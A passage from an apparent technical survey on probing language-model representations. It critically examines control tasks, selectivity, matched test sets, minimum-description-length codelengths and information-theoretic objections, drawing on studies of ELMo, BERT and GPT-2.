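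The origin control measures how well the probe could memorise positions if their labels were random. The paper therefore goes too far in saying that selectivity against this control measures what the probe decodes beyond a state's position. For the same reason, high control accuracy on words does not prove that a probe memorised the real tags. The origin control can also underestimate how useful position is. On GSM8K, Llama's score is higher on the within-position control than on the origin control, perhaps because the real success rate changes gradually along the chain. A linear probe can fit a gradual trend more easily than labels that vary randomly between positions.

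Even a large within-position gap does not rule out other explanations. Some questions may be easier than others and have many recovering states throughout their reasoning. A probe that detected easy questions would beat the within-position control, because the shuffle breaks the link between question and label. Shuffling the labels within each question's reasoning instead could test for this, since each question would keep its share of recovering states. Position would still need a separate control.

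The researchers also trained probes on one task and tested them on another. They dropped the origin control for this test because the two tasks' random position labels are unrelated, so a probe that memorised one set would gain nothing on the other. They kept the within-position control because success rates might follow a similar pattern in both tasks. On new tasks, the control probes scored 0.518 for Llama and 0.507 for Qwen, while the real probes scored 0.663 and 0.630. The real probes therefore detect something other than position that transfers between tasks, although they score much lower than on the tasks they were trained on.

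### Removing a nuisance variable from the test

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) applies another within-position control to small networks that track a running state, such as how many brackets are open at each point in a sequence. The control gives each sequence the whole series of labels from another sequence. This preserves the set of labels that occur at each position but assigns them to different sequences.

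Bracket depth has 11 possible labels, so random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. The control probes get about 24% right, which is the accuracy achievable by knowing only the position. Each bracket changes the depth by one, so depth is even after an even number of brackets and odd after an odd number. Position alone therefore rules out about half of the labels. Comparing the probe with the shuffled series, rather than with uniform chance, keeps this advantage from counting as part of the probe's success.

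The control accuracy stays at this baseline in every layer, and the real probes reach 100%, so position cannot explain their success. But the flat baseline does not measure what the probes could memorise, because only position links the control labels in training to those in the test.

For a harder property, Jiang removed the nuisance variables from the test data instead of measuring their effect. The probe had to identify which of two types the innermost open bracket was. Jiang scored it only at points where this bracket had opened at least eight tokens earlier. The current token and the position didn't help at these points, but a simple probe that only counted the brackets so far was right 75.5% of the time. Jiang therefore built a test set in which examples with different answers had the same bracket counts and the same last four tokens. On this set, a probe given only the counts and those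 tokens scores exactly 50%.

On the matched set, a probe on the third of four layers scored 96.1% when the transformer was trained to predict the bracket type and 54.3% when it was trained to predict depth. The matched variables cannot account for this difference. This kind of test is easier to interpret than a subtraction, but it rules out only explanations based on the variables that the researcher has matched, and ordinary text may not contain enough suitable pairs.

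### Predicting numbers instead of labels

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) tested six models, including BERT, GPT-2 and the older Word2Vec, for geographical knowledge. In one classification task, the probe predicts whether two countries share a border. The control accuracy, averaged over ten shuffles of the labels, was between 49% and 52% for every model, so the selectivities of 30 to 37 points are again just accuracy above guessing. Shuffled controls are also common in regression, where the probe predicts a number.

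For coordinates and population sizes, Liétard and colleagues compare errors rather than accuracies:

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real targets / error on the control targets).

A probe error reduction of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no improvement over the control, and a negative value means that the control did better. When the targets are shuffled individually, the best a control probe can do is predict the average target for every example. If it learns to do this and the error is mean squared error, its error is close to the variance of the target, and probe error reduction is close to R², the share of the variance that the probe explains.

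A control probe that overfits its shuffled targets will do worse than predicting the average, which makes the real probe look better. This seems to have happened with the populations of countries. Of the six models, GPT-2 had the largest linear-probe error but also the highest error reduction, at 0.372, because its control error was unusually high. Researchers who use error reduction should therefore report both errors, or at least check that the control error is close to the error from always predicting the average.

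Country is an obvious nuisance variable when a probe predicts the coordinates of cities. The data contain 3,527 cities and the split is random, so most large countries will have cities in both the training and test data. A probe could identify a city's country and predict a point near the middle of it, even if the representations contained nothing like a map. Shuffling the coordinates city by city cannot test for this. A better control would randomly swap the locations of whole countries while keeping each city's position relative to the others in its country.

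The results don't rule out the possibility that the probes memorised rough locations. The best city probe reduced the error by two thirds, but average errors across models were around 2,500 to 5,000 km, and Liétard and colleagues describe the predictions as fairly accurate by continent but not precise. A country-level control would show whether the probes could have done as well through such memorisation.

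### Do the representations already contain the control task?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object to control tasks in general. They developed a probe that uses the language model itself as the classifier. For part of speech, they give GPT-2 a sentence followed by one of its words, and the model must then produce a special symbol that stands for a tag. They put a prefix of 200 trainable vectors in front of the sentence, which steers GPT-2 towards the task while its own weights stay fixed.

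They compared this prompt with linear and MLP probes, on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag.

| Network | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Trained GPT-2 | MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Random weights | Prompt | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
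| Random weights | MLP | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Random weights | Linear | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

The two controls seem to conflict. On the random network, the prompt does little better on the real tags than always guessing the most common tag, which would score 12.6%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompt learns little by itself. But on trained GPT-2, the prompt gets 74.5% of the random tags right and is the least selective of the three.

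Li and colleagues blame the control task because they think it rests on the assumption that representations cannot encode anything about random labels, so that all of the control accuracy must come from the probe. Control accuracy must also depend on the representations, because it falls for all three probes when the network has random weights.

Control accuracy does depend on the representation, but a control task does not assume otherwise. The representation supplies the word's identity and the probe learns which tag goes with each word, so lower control accuracy on the random network may just mean that words are harder to identify from its representations.

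Selectivity is therefore a relative measure, for comparing probes on the same representation, or layers with the same probe, under a stated rival explanation. Even the comparison between the linear probe and the MLP in this experiment is imperfect, because the linear probe takes only GPT-2's last layer as input, while the MLP takes a weighted mixture of all layers.

The two results are compatible because a prefix works by steering the model's own computations, and a network with random weights has no useful computations to steer. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The prompt's failure on the random network therefore does not show that it learns little when the network is trained. With a trained network, it scores 74.5% on random tags, so it can learn many arbitrary labels.

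### Matching controls to explanations

In the table below, a positive gap means the probe scores higher on the real task than on the control. For a matched test set, it means the probe scores above chance.

| Control | What it randomises | What it keeps | What a positive gap means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across all examples | Which example has which label | The frequency of each label | The probe beats guessing, but may have memorised words or used any other cue |
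| Random label for each word | The label of each word type | The sentences, and words that occur in both training and test data | The probe does better than it does when it has to memorise an arbitrary label for each word |
| Random label for each position, topic or template | The label of each value | The inputs, and values that occur in both training and test data | The probe does better than it does when it has to memorise an arbitrary label for each value |
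| Real labels shuffled within each position, topic or template | Which examples with the same value have which label | The frequency of each label at each value | The variable's relation to the labels does not explain the whole score |
| Matched test set | Nothing | The real labels, with the nuisance variables balanced across them | The matched variables do not explain the score |
| Random-weight network | The network's weights | The architecture, inputs and real labels | Training made the property easier for this probe to decode |

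## How does description length charge a probe for its complexity?

A control task measures how much a probe can memorise, using labels the experimenter made up. Codelength instead adds a measure of the probe's complexity to its score on the real labels. It is based on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. The principle is that the best explanation for a set of data is the one that gives the shortest description of the data (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*).

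Suppose someone has to describe a string of 1,000 zeros and ones over the telephone. If the digits alternate, she can say "zero, one, repeated 500 times." If they alternate with three exceptions, she has to state the rule and the positions of the exceptions. If the digits came from coin tosses, she can hardly do better than read them all out. A rule complicated enough to produce those digits exactly would take about as long to state. The description therefore has to include the length of the rule, because otherwise the most complicated rule would always give the shortest description.

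Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, apply this to probes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations x₁, …, xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow from the representations by a simple rule, the message can be short. The researcher calculates the length of this message without sending it.

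### The cost of the labels

Without a probe, Alice can give each of the K possible labels a code of the same length. This uniform code uses log₂ K bits per label, or 1 bit for a true-or-false label and about 5.5 bits for one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

Suppose now that Alice and Bob both have the same trained probe. For each representation, the probe gives every label a probability, and they can agree to use short codes for likely labels and long codes for unlikely ones. With the best such code, a label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, one with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. The cost of all the labels is

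−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

This sum is the cross-entropy, the loss researchers normally minimise when training a classifier, so training a probe to predict labels is the same as training it to compress them. Most software computes cross-entropy with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts the result to bits.

Cross-entropy depends on how confident the probe is, whereas accuracy depends only on which label it ranks first. But a large probe can still bring its total cross-entropy on the training data close to zero by memorising every label, which stores the information about the labels in its weights. Bob doesn't have those weights, so the description length must also include the bits Alice needs to send them.

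The simplest way to pay is a two-part code, in which Alice sends the weights θ first and then the labels:

L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where L(θ) is the number of bits it takes to write down the weights. For neural networks this is hopelessly wasteful. An MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about 2.1 million weights when it reads ELMo's 1,024-number representations. At 16 bits per weight, the weights alone would take 33 million bits. The 950,028 training labels in the Penn Treebank data would cost a little over 5 million bits with no probe at all. Voita and Titov use two codes that avoid this waste.

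### The variational code

Most of a probe's weights do not need to be exact. If a weight can vary between 0.3 and 0.7 without affecting the predictions, Alice can send it roughly, and a rough number takes fewer bits. The variational code uses this by training a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Its length is

KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} [ Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ].

Here α is the prior, a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on before Alice sees the labels. The distribution β describes the weights after training, with a typical value and a spread for each. The second term is the cross-entropy from before, averaged over probes with weights drawn from β.

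The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe's weights. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ) over weights drawn from β, and it grows as β moves away from the prior. For example, suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the weight's distribution stays at the prior, it adds no bits. If training moves the mean to 1 and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1, the weight takes 3.3 bits. Making the standard deviation ten times smaller, 0.01, adds another 3.3 bits, for a total of 6.6.

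Alice still has to send one set of weights, which she picks at random from β. Once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can work out which random bits she used to pick them, so those bits can carry another message without making the transmission longer. The formula therefore subtracts them from the description length. Researchers call this the "bits back" argument.

Training minimises the whole expression, so the probe becomes more complex only where this saves more bits in encoding the labels than it adds in describing the probe. Voita and Titov use a prior that favours weights of zero and removes whole units from the probe. The researcher can then count the remaining units to see how large a probe it took to predict the property.

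### The online code

With the online code, also called the prequential code, Alice never sends the probe's weights. She and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on this block, and Alice uses the probe to encode the next block. Once Bob has decoded it, both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat this until Alice has sent every label. Bob always has the same probe as Alice because he has the same data and follows the same procedure.

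If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, with t_S = n, the length of the code is

t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations),

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. The first term pays for the block that Alice sends without a probe. Each term in the sum is the cross-entropy of a block under a probe that has not seen it. Alice pays for a complex probe indirectly, because it needs many examples before it predicts well and the labels cost more until then.

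To compute the online code:

1. Shuffle the examples and fix their order, keeping examples from the same passage in the same block.
2. Choose where the blocks end. Voita and Titov end the first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly double the share each time until they reach 100%, which gives 11 blocks.
3. Charge log₂ K bits for each label in the first block.
4. Train a probe on the first block and add its cross-entropy on the second block, in bits.
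5. Train a new probe on the first two blocks and add its cross-entropy on the third. Continue until every block has been paid for.
6. To estimate the cost of the probe separately, train one more probe on all the data and subtract its cross-entropy on those same data from the total.

With these blocks, steps 3 to 5 require training ten probes for every cell of a probe map. The sizes of the ten training sets add up to about 100% of the data, so if each probe makes the same number of passes over its examples, training all ten takes about as long as training one ordinary probe.

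If training stops when the loss on a development set stops improving, Bob also needs the development labels, which the codelength does not include. The order of the examples also affects the codelength. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders.

### An example with 1,000 labels

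An invented example has 1,000 binary labels in four blocks. One probe learns a real property, and another learns control labels, which are assigned to each word at random and stay the same wherever that word appears.

| Labels | Examples the probe has trained on | Real: bits per label | Real: total bits | Control: bits per label | Control: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
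| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.5 | 300 |
| All | | | 330 | | 655 |

Suppose that, after training on all 1,000 examples, both probes fit them at 100 bits. The final fit doesn't distinguish the two tasks, but the codelength does, at 330 bits for the real property and 655 for the control labels. Subtracting the 100 bits leaves the part of the codelength due to the probe, which is 230 bits for the real property and 555 for the control.

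The control labels take more bits to encode because the probe has to see each word before it can know the word's label. Donoway and colleagues discuss a similar situation, in which a learner has to encounter every concept in a set. With 1,000 equally common concepts, this takes about 7,500 examples on average. Word frequencies in real text are very uneven, so seeing all the rare words takes even longer. For a real property, a few hundred examples may be enough to find a rule that also covers words the probe has never seen.

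The online code is closely related to the area under a learning curve, which plots a probe's performance against the size of its training set. Zhang and Bowman trained their probes on only 1% of the data to separate trained networks from untrained ones, and Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer to make probes more selective. Voita and Titov see these adjustments as two ways of measuring the strength of the regularity that connects representations and labels. The online code replaces reducing the training data by covering many training set sizes, and the variational code replaces shrinking the hidden layer by choosing the probe's size during training.

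### Compression and what to compare it with

Codelengths for different properties are hard to compare directly because their datasets differ in size and number of labels. Researchers therefore often report compression, which is the length of the uniform code divided by the probe's codelength. In the example, compression is about 3.0 (1,000/330) for the real property and about 1.5 (1,000/655) for the control labels.

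Some papers invert the compression ratio. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) both report compression using the online code. In the first, a higher number is better. The second divides the online codelength by the uniform codelength, so a lower number is better. A compression of 3.0 by the first definition is 0.33 by the second.

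A compression above 1 does not show that the representations contain anything about the property. If 90% of binary labels are "true", Alice can ignore the representations and use a short code for "true", which averages 0.47 bits per label and gives a compression of 2.1. For unbalanced labels, comparing the codelength with the length of this simple code is more informative. Compression also depends on the size of the dataset, since the bits needed to describe the probe are spread over more labels in a larger dataset.

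A short code does not rule out a superficial explanation either. The earlier probe for ambition that only detects the word "goal" would learn that simple rule from a few examples and achieve a very short codelength. Codelength is longer when a probe has to memorise thousands of separate facts, but it is short when a simple cue is enough, whether or not that cue is the property the researcher had in mind. The controls for topic, position or template are therefore as necessary with codelength as with accuracy.

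### Does the difference really measure the probe?

Every bit that Alice sends in the online code encodes a label, so attributing 230 of the 330 bits to the probe's complexity is an interpretation. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines when that interpretation is justified. It considers the same difference, online codelength minus the final model's cross-entropy on its training data, and proves that under one condition this difference is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. That description length is measured relative to the weights that the same training procedure would tend to produce from these inputs if the labels varied.

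The condition requires the trained model to give the actual training labels at least as high a probability as would an observer who knows how training works but sees only the trained weights and the inputs. It fails when the model fits its training data badly, because the model then gives those labels a low probability. According to Yang and colleagues, it also fails under strong memorisation, when the exact labels can almost be worked out from the weights and the observer's probability is close to 1.

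They could not check the condition directly, so they tested whether the difference behaves as a measure of complexity should. Across 540 image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, it had a 0.92 correlation with the gap between training and test performance. Of the 99 networks they trained on the harder CIFAR-100, three fitted their training data so badly that the difference was negative, which makes no sense for a measure of complexity.

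None of these networks was a probe, and probes may often fail to meet the condition. A linear probe can fit a difficult property badly, and a control probe has to memorise its labels. In the invented example, it is reasonable to conclude that the control labels took more learning than the real ones, but less reasonable to claim that the control probe stores 555 bits.

Donoway and colleagues define excess description length as the online codelength minus n times the final model's average loss per label, measured on a test set instead of the training data. They developed it to measure how much a model learns during fine-tuning that also helps with new examples.

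The two differences diverge when the experimenter shuffles the labels example by example. Each of the 1,000 labels is then like a coin toss, and the online code takes about 1,000 bits. A large probe could still memorise all the labels and encode them in 100 bits, so the probe itself would appear to take up 900 bits. But each test label would take about 1 bit to encode, so the excess description length would be about zero.

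Random control labels that stay the same for each word give an excess description length above zero, because they carry over to the test data. If the control probe in the example needed 0.4 bits per test label, its excess description length would be 655 − 400 = 255 bits. A researcher who expects zero for every kind of random label would wrongly conclude that something had leaked.

### Real and random tags in ELMo

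Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with ELMo, using the same data and kind of control task. They used the MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one of the least selective probes in the earlier paper. They added layer 0, ELMo's word vectors before the LSTMs process the sentence. Accuracy in the table is for the standard probe on the test set, and codelengths are in thousands of bits (kbits).

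| Layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Online code: real | Online code: control | Variational code: real | Variational code: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags have a much longer code. The layer-0 vector for "run" is the same in every sentence, so the probe cannot tell the noun from the verb, but it can learn the random tag for "run" because that tag never changes. The code for the random tags is longer because learning them takes many more bits.

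Voita and Titov conclude that codelength is correct on this layer and accuracy is wrong, but that depends on the question. Accuracy correctly shows that a word vector determines the control tag more fully than the real tag. It misleads only as a measure of how simply the tags relate to the vectors, which is usually what a researcher wants to know.

The control code also has a minimum length that doesn't depend on ELMo. Nobody can predict the random tag of a word that has not yet occurred, so any code must encode each distinct word's tag in full at least once. In a corpus with 40,000 distinct words and random tags of 4 bits each, no code could average less than 160 kbits. The real tags have no such minimum, since a word's ending and context can reveal its tag the first time it appears.

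The control codes are five to six times as long as the real ones on layers 1 and 2 but only about 1.6 to 1.7 times as long on layer 0, although the paper describes them as at least twice as long. Both the variational and online codes are shorter for the real tags than for the control on every layer. The two methods also give similar lengths, with the online code between 6% and 17% longer. Voita and Titov found this similarity surprising because earlier work on image classifiers had obtained much worse compression from a variational code than from an online one.

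The code for the real tags is shorter on layer 1 than on layer 2. But the control code is 6.2 times as long as the real code on layer 2 and 5.4 times as long on layer 1, so layer 2 does better relative to the control. Accuracy likewise favors layer 1 and selectivity favors layer 2, so codelength does not settle whether layer 1 represents part of speech better or just makes words easier to identify. Making words easy to identify is not enough to give a short code for the real tags, however. Words are easiest to identify on layer 0, where the control code is shortest, but the code for the real tags is longest there.

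The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs. The probe starts with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and training removes the units that do not save enough bits. The table lists how many remain.

| Layer | Real tags: inputs, first and second hidden layer | Control tags: inputs, first and second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
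| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

Training shrinks the probe without the manual search that Hewitt and Liang needed, and shrinks it much more for real tags than for control tags. On layer 1, the remaining units have about 40,000 connections between them after training on the real tags and about 307,000 after training on the control tags.

### Stability across probes and seeds

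A researcher has to choose a probe's size before training it, and this choice can reverse the result when accuracy is the measure. Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, and only the two with 50 units per layer were more accurate on the real tags. Both codes were shorter for the real tags in all ten cases. On layers 1 and 2, all ten probes were also more accurate on the real tags, so the eight failures occurred only on layer 0, where words have no context.

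Voita and Titov conclude that codelength makes it unnecessary to search for good probe settings. There is good evidence for this on the real tags, where the online code for layer 0 varies only between 163 and 173 kbits across the ten probes. But the control code varies between 275 and 438 kbits and is longest for the smallest probes, which are worst at memorising. The control code is therefore longer than the real-tag code for every probe, but the size of the gap depends on the probe.

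The ten probes also differ only in depth and width. None was linear, and Voita and Titov did not vary the learning rate or the optimiser type. Donoway and colleagues point out that the online code depends on the whole training procedure. For instance, a high learning rate may improve the final model but make early predictions worse, which lengthens the code. Researchers should therefore use the same training procedure for every cell in a map.

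A random seed determines the probe's starting weights and the order of its training data. With one seed, the standard probe scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another, it scored 97.38% and 97.48%, so the order of the layers changed. Over five seeds, the layers' codelengths stayed clearly apart. One likely reason is that the online code adds up losses over almost a million labels and at many stages of training, while the layers' accuracies differ by fewer than 100 of the 56,684 test words. Repeating the experiment with new seeds tests whether retraining the probe would change the result, but not whether using other sentences would.

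### Trained and random networks

Voita and Titov also compared codelengths on trained ELMo with those on a version whose LSTM layers had random weights. Both versions kept the trained word vectors of layer 0, so any difference comes from training the layers above. In each of the seven tasks, the probe saw only the representations of one or two marked spans of text. In six of them, it labelled parts of speech, phrases (constituents), grammatical dependencies, named entities, semantic roles such as the agent of an action, or relations between two things. In the seventh, coreference, it decided whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

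The table gives codelengths in kbits. The last row repeats the coreference task with the variational code.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1: trained | Layer 1: random | Layer 2: trained | Layer 2: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 192 | 294 | 216 | 294 |
| Constituents | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 | 680 | 1,074 |
| Dependencies | 175 | 74 | 106 | 82 | 106 |
| Entities | 40 | 27 | 35 | 26 | 35 |
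| Semantic roles | 381 | 212 | 365 | 245 | 363 |
| Coreference | 60 | 51 | 65 | 55 | 65 |
| Relations | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| Coreference, variational code | 57.4 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 56.8 | 54.3 |

The online code is shorter for the trained network than for the random one on every task and at both layers. Voita and Titov present this as an advantage over accuracy, but in these experiments the standard probe's accuracy is also higher for the trained network every time. For part of speech on layer 1, accuracy is 97.8% on the trained network and 95.7% on the random one. The probe therefore makes almost twice as many errors on the random network, while its online code is about 1.5 times as long. The two accuracies look close only because both are near 100%.

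The codelengths are more useful for measuring how much of the benefit of context depends on training. For dependencies, going from layer 0 to layer 1 saves 101 kbits in the trained network and 69 kbits in the random one, so random weights provide 68% of the trained network's saving. For part of speech, they provide 62%. The traces of neighbouring words in a random layer seem to provide most of the benefit for these two tasks. Random weights provide only 12% of the saving for constituents and 9% for semantic roles. Voita and Titov report that the random network gains at most half as much from context as the trained network on all tasks, but they compare compression ratios, which make the gap look larger than it is in bits.

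The advantage of training has one exception, which the paper's summary doesn't mention. For coreference on layer 2, the variational code is 56.8 kbits with the trained network and 54.3 kbits with the random one. The variational probe may be responsible, since it was 90.3% accurate on the trained layer, compared with 92.2% for the standard probe. On the random layer, the two probes were almost equally accurate. A codelength only shows that a code of that length exists, and a better-trained probe might find a shorter one. Voita and Titov report five seeds only for the part-of-speech experiment, so it is unclear whether the 2.5-kbit difference would recur in another run.

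The results contradict two other general statements in the paper. The first is that even random layers do better than layer 0 with both codes, but they do worse for coreference with the online code, at 65 kbits compared with 60. The second is that layer 2 of the trained network is worse than layer 1 on all tasks, but it is slightly better for entities and relations with the online code. Although these exceptions are small, a researcher who reads a probe map cell by cell will see many differences of this size.

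### Recent uses of codelength

All of these measurements come from ELMo, so we have no reason to expect the same ratios in a transformer with dozens of layers. Later researchers have applied the online code, sometimes modified, to other models.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies it to Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. To save memory, the researchers keep updating the same probe, mixing some older examples into each new batch, instead of training a new probe on all the earlier data at each step. This shortcut is reasonable, but updating the probe on only part of the earlier data may make it predict the next batch less well, so the codelengths are not directly comparable with those of the original method.

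The Chronos paper also includes a control task, and proposes that a selective probe should fail to compress the control labels, so that their codelength is about equal to the uniform code's, or longer. This standard is sensible if every example has its own random label, but it would be too strict if a word gets the same label every time it occurs. In Voita and Titov's experiment, the online code compressed such repeated labels by a factor of 7 to 17, because most words in a text have occurred before.

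Codelength can also be used to evaluate other ways of explaining a model. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, study methods that score each word of a prompt for its influence on the answer. They gave five language models, from GPT2-XL to Qwen2.5-7B, passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. They then used a small classifier to predict whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory. The classifier's input was the five highest word scores in the passage, not the model's hidden activations.

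Sun and colleagues first used mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one thing from knowing another, to measure how much the scores revealed. They added the online code because their estimate of mutual information has no penalty for complexity and can overfit. The two measures showed similar trends. The penalty may have made little difference because a classifier with only five numbers as input can memorise far less than a probe with 4,096. On the contradictory passages, the best method was usually one that removes each word in turn and records the effect on the answer, although its results varied a lot between models and datasets. Scores based on gradients or on the model's attention revealed little.

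## Can the representation and the probe be separated at all?

Researchers use selectivity and codelength to avoid crediting the network with what the probe learned. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that separating the two makes no sense if the aim is to measure how much information a representation contains about a property. For that aim, it recommends using the best probe researchers can train, however complex. The paper also proves that even a perfect measurement of this kind would reveal nothing about the network.

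### The objection from mutual information

Let T be the property, such as a word's part of speech, and R the representation. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits it takes to encode T without any clues, and H(T | R) is the average number for someone who has the representation. The difference between them is the mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Nobody knows the true probabilities that go into H(T | R), but a probe gives an estimate. Its average cross-entropy on new examples, H_q(T | R), is equal to H(T | R) plus a KL divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A KL divergence is never negative, so

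I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest one. For English part-of-speech tags, Pimentel and colleagues put H(T) at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on multilingual BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the representations contain at least 3.38 bits about the tag. Limiting the probe's hidden layer to ten units might lower this bound, but it wouldn't change the representations.

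The proof about the network uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem which says that no computation on some data can add information about anything else. If S is the sentence and the network computes R from S, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

Now suppose the network never gives two different sentences the same representation. Someone could then in principle compute the sentence from the representation, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), and the two quantities must be equal. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild. If we ignore the limited precision of numbers in a computer, there are so many more possible vectors than sentences that two sentences are extremely unlikely to share one.

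This proof doesn't depend on training. A network with random weights contains just as much information about part of speech as BERT does, if it gives different sentences different representations. The same is true of every layer whose vectors reflect the whole sentence. With perfect probes, nearly every cell in a row of a probe map would have the same value, and that value would be a property of the language rather than the network.

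Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks directly. A lookup table with no trained weights is the best solution to a control task, so choosing the most selective probe means choosing one that is bad at memorising. They ask why researchers should penalise memorisation, when learning words is a large part of learning a language. That is true of people, but it doesn't resolve Hewitt and Liang's worry. A probe that memorises each word's usual tag could do the same from the raw text, so its success isn't evidence that the network learned anything about grammar.

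### What the proof does not cover

The equality holds for perfect probes, but Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that probes trained on real datasets don't do equally well on every lossless representation.

They compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that are the same in every sentence, in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. They call the difference between the two representations the gain,

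gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

where c is a "control function" that replaces each BERT vector with the fastText vector of the same word. The true gain cannot be negative, because under their assumption the BERT vector identifies the word and so contains everything that the fastText vector does. But the estimated gain for part of speech was negative in six of the eleven languages. In the other five, it was at most 8.8% of H(T).

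In Turkish, the best probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Apart from sampling error, the BERT probe must therefore have missed at least 0.13 bits of available information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set, which had 37,769 words for Turkish. They acknowledge that a network may make information easier to extract without adding any, and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

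Even someone who accepts the objection and uses the best available probe measures what that probe can learn from the amount of data used. The theorem gives a good reason not to call this "the information in the representation". But it doesn't show that the measurement is worthless, because what a limited predictor can learn from a representation depends on the network.

### Do selectivity and gain pick the same probes?

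Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They begin by rearranging the terms above to give the probe's cross-entropy loss:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL.

From this they conclude, as Hewitt and Liang had said, that a low loss can come either from a representation with a lot of information or from a probe that has learned the task well. But the KL term is never negative, so the loss cannot fall below H(T) − I(T; R), and a loss near zero means that the representation contains nearly all the information needed. The equation does support the weaker claim that one representation may give a lower loss than another either because it contains more information or because the probe fits it better.

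Zhu and Rudzicz argue that selectivity and gain are equivalent criteria for choosing a probe if both use cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Their proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation, so a control probe can learn only how common each label is. This is true of labels shuffled example by example, but not of Hewitt and Liang's control task, where accuracy varied widely between probes. In the proof, they treat this variation as irrelevant, although selectivity is meant to measure it.

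Zhu and Rudzicz also tested selectivity and gain on part-of-speech probes for multilingual BERT, using over 10,000 combinations of settings. The rank correlation between the two criteria, which would be 1 if they put the probes in the same order and about 0 if their orders were unrelated, was 0.16 for English, 0.14 for Spanish and 0.09 for French. These correlations are weak, but Zhu and Rudzicz describe them as a high level of agreement because they are similar to the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of each criterion, which are also weak, at 0.06 to 0.18.

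The two criteria led to similar rules of thumb. A small amount of weight decay helped, stopping before about 24,000 training steps could hurt, and probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than probes without a hidden layer. A researcher could use either criterion to avoid bad settings, but the two won't necessarily select the same probe. Randomising the labels and randomising the representation can even lead to opposite conclusions, as they did for the prompt-based probe of Li and colleagues.

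### Information that a limited predictor can use

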